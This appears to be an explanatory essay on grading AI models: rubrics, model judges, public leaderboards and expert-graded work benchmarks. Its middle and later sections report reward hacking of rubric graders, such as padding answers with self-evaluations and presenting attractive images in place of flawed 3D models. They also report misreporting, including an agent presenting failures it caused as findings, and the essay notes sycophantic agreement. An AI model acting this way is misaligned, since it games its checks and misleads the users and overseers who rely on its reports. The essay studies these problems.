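The other remedy was to give users more control over the chatbot's personality. Many users would probably choose a flattering one, as most participants did in a study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Personalization can also increase flattery even when users don't ask for it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

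Replacing the users with a model judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grades from a judge whose written criteria emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate of inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

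## Grading free text with rubrics, model judges and experts

Evaluators can write a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response) and check each criterion separately, instead of asking users whether they like the response. As with an answer key, somebody sets the standard before the model answers. But deciding whether an essay "explains the main risk clearly" still takes judgment, which usually comes from a language model.

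### Adding up the points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer does, and negative points if it describes a fault. A model judge, a language model prompted to grade, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total positive points available.

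Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to get urgent care, 5 for explaining the warning signs and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose. Four possible answers would score as follows:

| What the answer contains | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care and the dangerous dose | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Urgent care only | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Urgent care, warning signs and the dangerous dose | 7 of 15 | 47% |
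| Warning signs only | 5 of 15 | 33% |

The thorough answer with the dangerous dose scores higher than the harmless answer that only explains the warning signs, because good points can offset bad ones. The physicians may not have intended this. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, avoids the problem in its main measure. A submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The drawback is that a nearly finished memo with one invented citation scores the same as an empty submission.

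The score also depends on the judge reading the answer correctly. If the judge overlooks the dangerous dose in the first answer, the score rises from 13% to 67%. On a long rubric, random mistakes partly cancel out, but a judge that regularly misses the same kind of fault will overrate answers that have it. Even a careful judge can't deduct points for a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Rubric scores as rewards

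A rubric score is a number, so developers can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which guided training with one fixed set of broad principles for every task. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, instead used criteria specific to each prompt. Researchers have since applied such rubrics to medicine, science, the humanities and agents. According to *EvoRS* (2026), many recent methods also generate or update the criteria during training.

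Specific criteria are easier for a judge to apply. A judge has to know the right answer to apply the criterion "the answer is accurate", but it can apply "the answer warns against taking this drug during pregnancy" just by looking for the warning, because the person who wrote the criterion supplied the medical knowledge. In this respect, a specific rubric resembles an answer key with many small entries.

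Judges can also provide a useful reward without a rubric. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to choose between stated options, then used it as the only reward for training a second model to answer questions. The second model's share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%, with no answer key for those questions. But the judge had learned from 12,800 decisions, most with known answers, so the method still depended on an answer key at an earlier stage.

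A model trained with rubric rewards can learn to meet the criteria without improving its answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the summary contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites an experiment in which models misled the graders by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

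GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, can strongly reinforce such tricks. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, three about presentation and seven about content. On a hard question, none of 16 sampled answers meets any of the content criteria, but four use a template that meets all three presentation criteria. Those four score 30% and the rest score 0. GRPO gives each of the four an advantage of 1.73, the same as if they were the only correct answers out of 16 to a mathematics problem. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes the difference between scoring 30% and scoring 100%.

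*Rubric Dropout* measured the problem by training a model in the standard way and tracking quality with a separate signal not used in training. The training reward and the separate signal diverged, which the paper attributes to the model exploiting the reward rather than to bias in the judge.

The remedy for a grading error depends on whether the rubric or the judge is at fault. Suppose a criterion is "cites a clinical guideline" and the model invents one. A judge that awards the points has followed the rubric, so the criterion should be changed to require a real guideline. If the criterion already requires a real guideline, the judge needs a way to check that the guideline exists. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits Mahmoud and colleagues with separating these two kinds of failure.

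Most of the proposed remedies change the rubric:

- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs it before training. It simulates how a model might exploit the criteria, then rewrites them to catch the resulting bad answers.
- *MetaRubric* revises it during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements.
- *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random selection of the criteria at every step, and scores all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria.

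*RubricArmor* objects that rubrics revised during training respond only to tricks the model has already used. The objection is fair, but a simulation can miss tricks that a long training run would find, so the two approaches seem complementary.

Randomly dropping criteria takes little work, but when all criteria carry equal points, it leaves an answer's average score unchanged, so the template above still earns 30% on average. The benefit has to come from making the reward for a narrow trick vary from step to step. If five of the ten criteria remain at each step, the template earns nothing in about 8% of steps and 60% in another 8%, while an answer that meets every criterion always earns 100%.

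Researchers rarely know a judge's faults in advance, so it is hard to test whether a remedy works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by planting known biases in the judge and observing how they lead to exploitation during training. The paper also presents an automated method for detecting exploitation from a model's answers. Planted biases are a good test of such a detector, although real ones may be subtler.

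### Correcting a judge's biases

A model judge can score one response at a time or choose the better of two. Ranking 20 responses takes 20 gradings if the judge scores each one and 190 if it compares every pair. But a judge may give most competent responses the same score out of 10, whereas a direct comparison forces it to look for a difference.

In comparisons, a judge may also favor whichever response it reads first. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and coming first adds 1 to a response's log-odds of winning. A then wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The usual correction is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results, which here gives the correct 50%.

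Swapping doesn't restore the exact margin, though. If A should win 62% of the time, the same bias gives it 82% when it's shown first and 38% when it's shown second. The average is 60%, so A still wins, but by a slightly smaller margin. Some evaluators instead count a win only when the judge picks the same response in both orders, and record a tie otherwise.

Length bias is harder to correct because a longer response is sometimes better. AlpacaEval 2.0 fits a regression to a model judge's verdicts to estimate the win rate at equal lengths, much as Stiennon and colleagues did for human raters. If a model's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, this adjustment removes credit the model deserves.

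A model judge may also favor its own writing. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, found that the models it tested preferred their own output to better work by people (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Using a judge from another developer may not solve this, because different models can share preferences, as the learned metrics did in Kovacs and colleagues' translation experiments.

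None of these corrections, including swapping the order of the answers, helps when a judge can't tell which answer is better. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

### Ratings from public votes

Preference leaderboards collect comparisons from the public. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter their own prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. The site then estimates ratings from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to turn raters' choices into rewards. Here it gives each language model one rating for all its answers, instead of scoring each answer separately.

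The ratings use a scale on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If model A has rating R(A) and model B has rating R(B), the predicted chance that a voter chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts that the leading model wins 64% of the votes. After 1,000 votes between two equally good models, chance alone leaves the gap uncertain by about 22 points either way, so small differences in rank often mean little.

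The formula also shows that the ratings measure how often visitors choose a model's answers to the questions they happen to ask. The ratings therefore reflect those visitors' taste for agreeable answers, which the previous section described.

The site's operators offer a version of the ratings that adjusts for style by adding terms for features such as length, headings, lists and bold text to the regression that produces the ratings. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and A's answer is always twice as long. If votes between other models show that doubling the length is enough by itself to win 60% of votes, the adjusted ratings of A and B are equal. As with length, the adjustment doesn't distinguish useful lists from decorative ones.

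In 2025, critics also objected that some large developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the published score. With ten equally good versions and 1,000 votes for each, the top one will appear about 17 points better than it is.

The operators replied that every developer could test before release, and that submitting more versions than a competitor wasn't unfair to that competitor. This answers the complaint about access, but not the one about inflation. Collecting new votes on the chosen version alone would remove the inflation. Even then, a developer who tries many versions can select the one that best suits the visitors' tastes, and new votes from similar visitors would confirm its high rating.

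### Paid projects graded by people

Another option is to ask whether a paying client would accept the work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some from other sources. The final set has 240 projects in fields including architecture, video and data analysis. Each includes the original instructions, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

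Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. They switched to an overall judgment, in which an evaluator reads the instructions, examines the AI's work and the professional's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

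They report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% would agree 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. The results are more credible because evaluators had a professional's work to compare against and wrote a justification for every verdict. But they knew which work was the AI's, which could have made them harsher.

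Scores have risen quickly since then. Eight months after the benchmark's launch, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the 400-point scale, a model with an automation rate of 2.5% is 636 points behind the professionals, while a model at 41.3% is 61 points behind.

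The benchmark's team also tested whether model judges could replace the human evaluators. The judges ranked the models in the right order but scored them far too high. They put GPT-5.5's rate at almost three times its true value of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times its true value of 8.3%.

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, while the 3D model it built was flawed. To notice this, an evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect the shapes, and current agents are weak at operating such software. A judge that misses these flaws could still be useful for ranking models, but it would be dangerous to use as a reward. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which would cancel the error if the judge overrated all work equally, but a judge that accepts fake pictures would train a model to produce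 more of them.

Expert grading can also give very different results depending on the tasks. In OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, experts compared work by models and people without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching people in nearly all the sectors covered. Weeks later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%.

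The hidden authorship may explain part of this difference, but the tasks probably explain more. Models did best on GDPval when the prompt contained all the information they needed, and worse when they had to infer what a request left unstated. Freelance projects are longer and involve many kinds of files. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excluded projects that required interacting with people.

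### Epoch's own work

Epoch's tests come closer to covering a whole job, since its staff know what they would accept from a colleague. In October 2026, they gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output with the rubrics they would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

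The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. Someone at Epoch would have had to reject or revise every output.

In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric might give the report points for running the experiment, analyzing the data and reporting a finding, even though the report would be worse than useless to a reader who believed it.

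Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the group's graphic style, but the model produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer had drawn a simple one. The models did improve on well-defined work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more.

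This ranking differs sharply from several benchmarks released or updated around the same time:

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | About equal |
| Agents' Last Exam, multi-step professional tasks with partial credit | 5.5 points ahead |
| GDPx, 206 tasks in fields such as finance and chip design | Well ahead |
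| Epoch's staff grading | 17 points behind |

The Agents' Last Exam figure comes from OpenAI's own announcement, and the leaderboard had excluded nine of the 122 tasks for Fable but none for Astra. GDPx is independent of both companies. Astra ranked first overall on GDPx, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found it poor at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

Some users' impressions fit Epoch's grading better than they fit the benchmarks. The blogger thezvi collected reactions to the model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and most were negative. At the media company Every, a 30-person team tried it on their real work, and nobody who tried it switched back to it. Several mathematicians and scientists, however, praised it for solving problems that other models couldn't. In thezvi's view, Astra is very good at producing what an AI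 grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This would explain the pattern, but the reactions are informal, and no experiment has tested the explanation.

Epoch's result is limited too, because it reflects one organization's standards and comes from only 11 tasks. A lead of just over 60 points on three of them would be enough to produce a 17-point gap. The disagreement is still informative, since a benchmark average can hide a weakness that matters to one employer. An employer's own test can also miss strengths that matter elsewhere.

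### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think these disagreements are part of a wider pattern. They describe a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and their performance on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, because it has driven the gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where nobody has defined success precisely.

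METR's tests from November 2026 also point to such a gap. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the length of the tasks that leading models can complete had been doubling every four months. METR recently added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

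The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own. They rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

A lack of evaluation doesn't fully explain these failures. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their results instead of changing the research. So model judges can be strict and fairly accurate about a written paper, even though they were too generous about freelance work in unfamiliar file formats. It is also much easier to recognize that a paper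 is bad than to work out which new experiment would make it good.

The study covers two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders because ordinary peer review is so unreliable. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The original authors had spent months on the same question, so their judgment is better informed, though not impartial.

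There is good evidence for a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Scores on a mathematics test and scores from a client's judgment have different units, so comparing them doesn't show which ability is improving faster. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge work that no program can check, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. That is fast progress on work without an answer key, although freelance projects come with clear instructions, unlike research questions.
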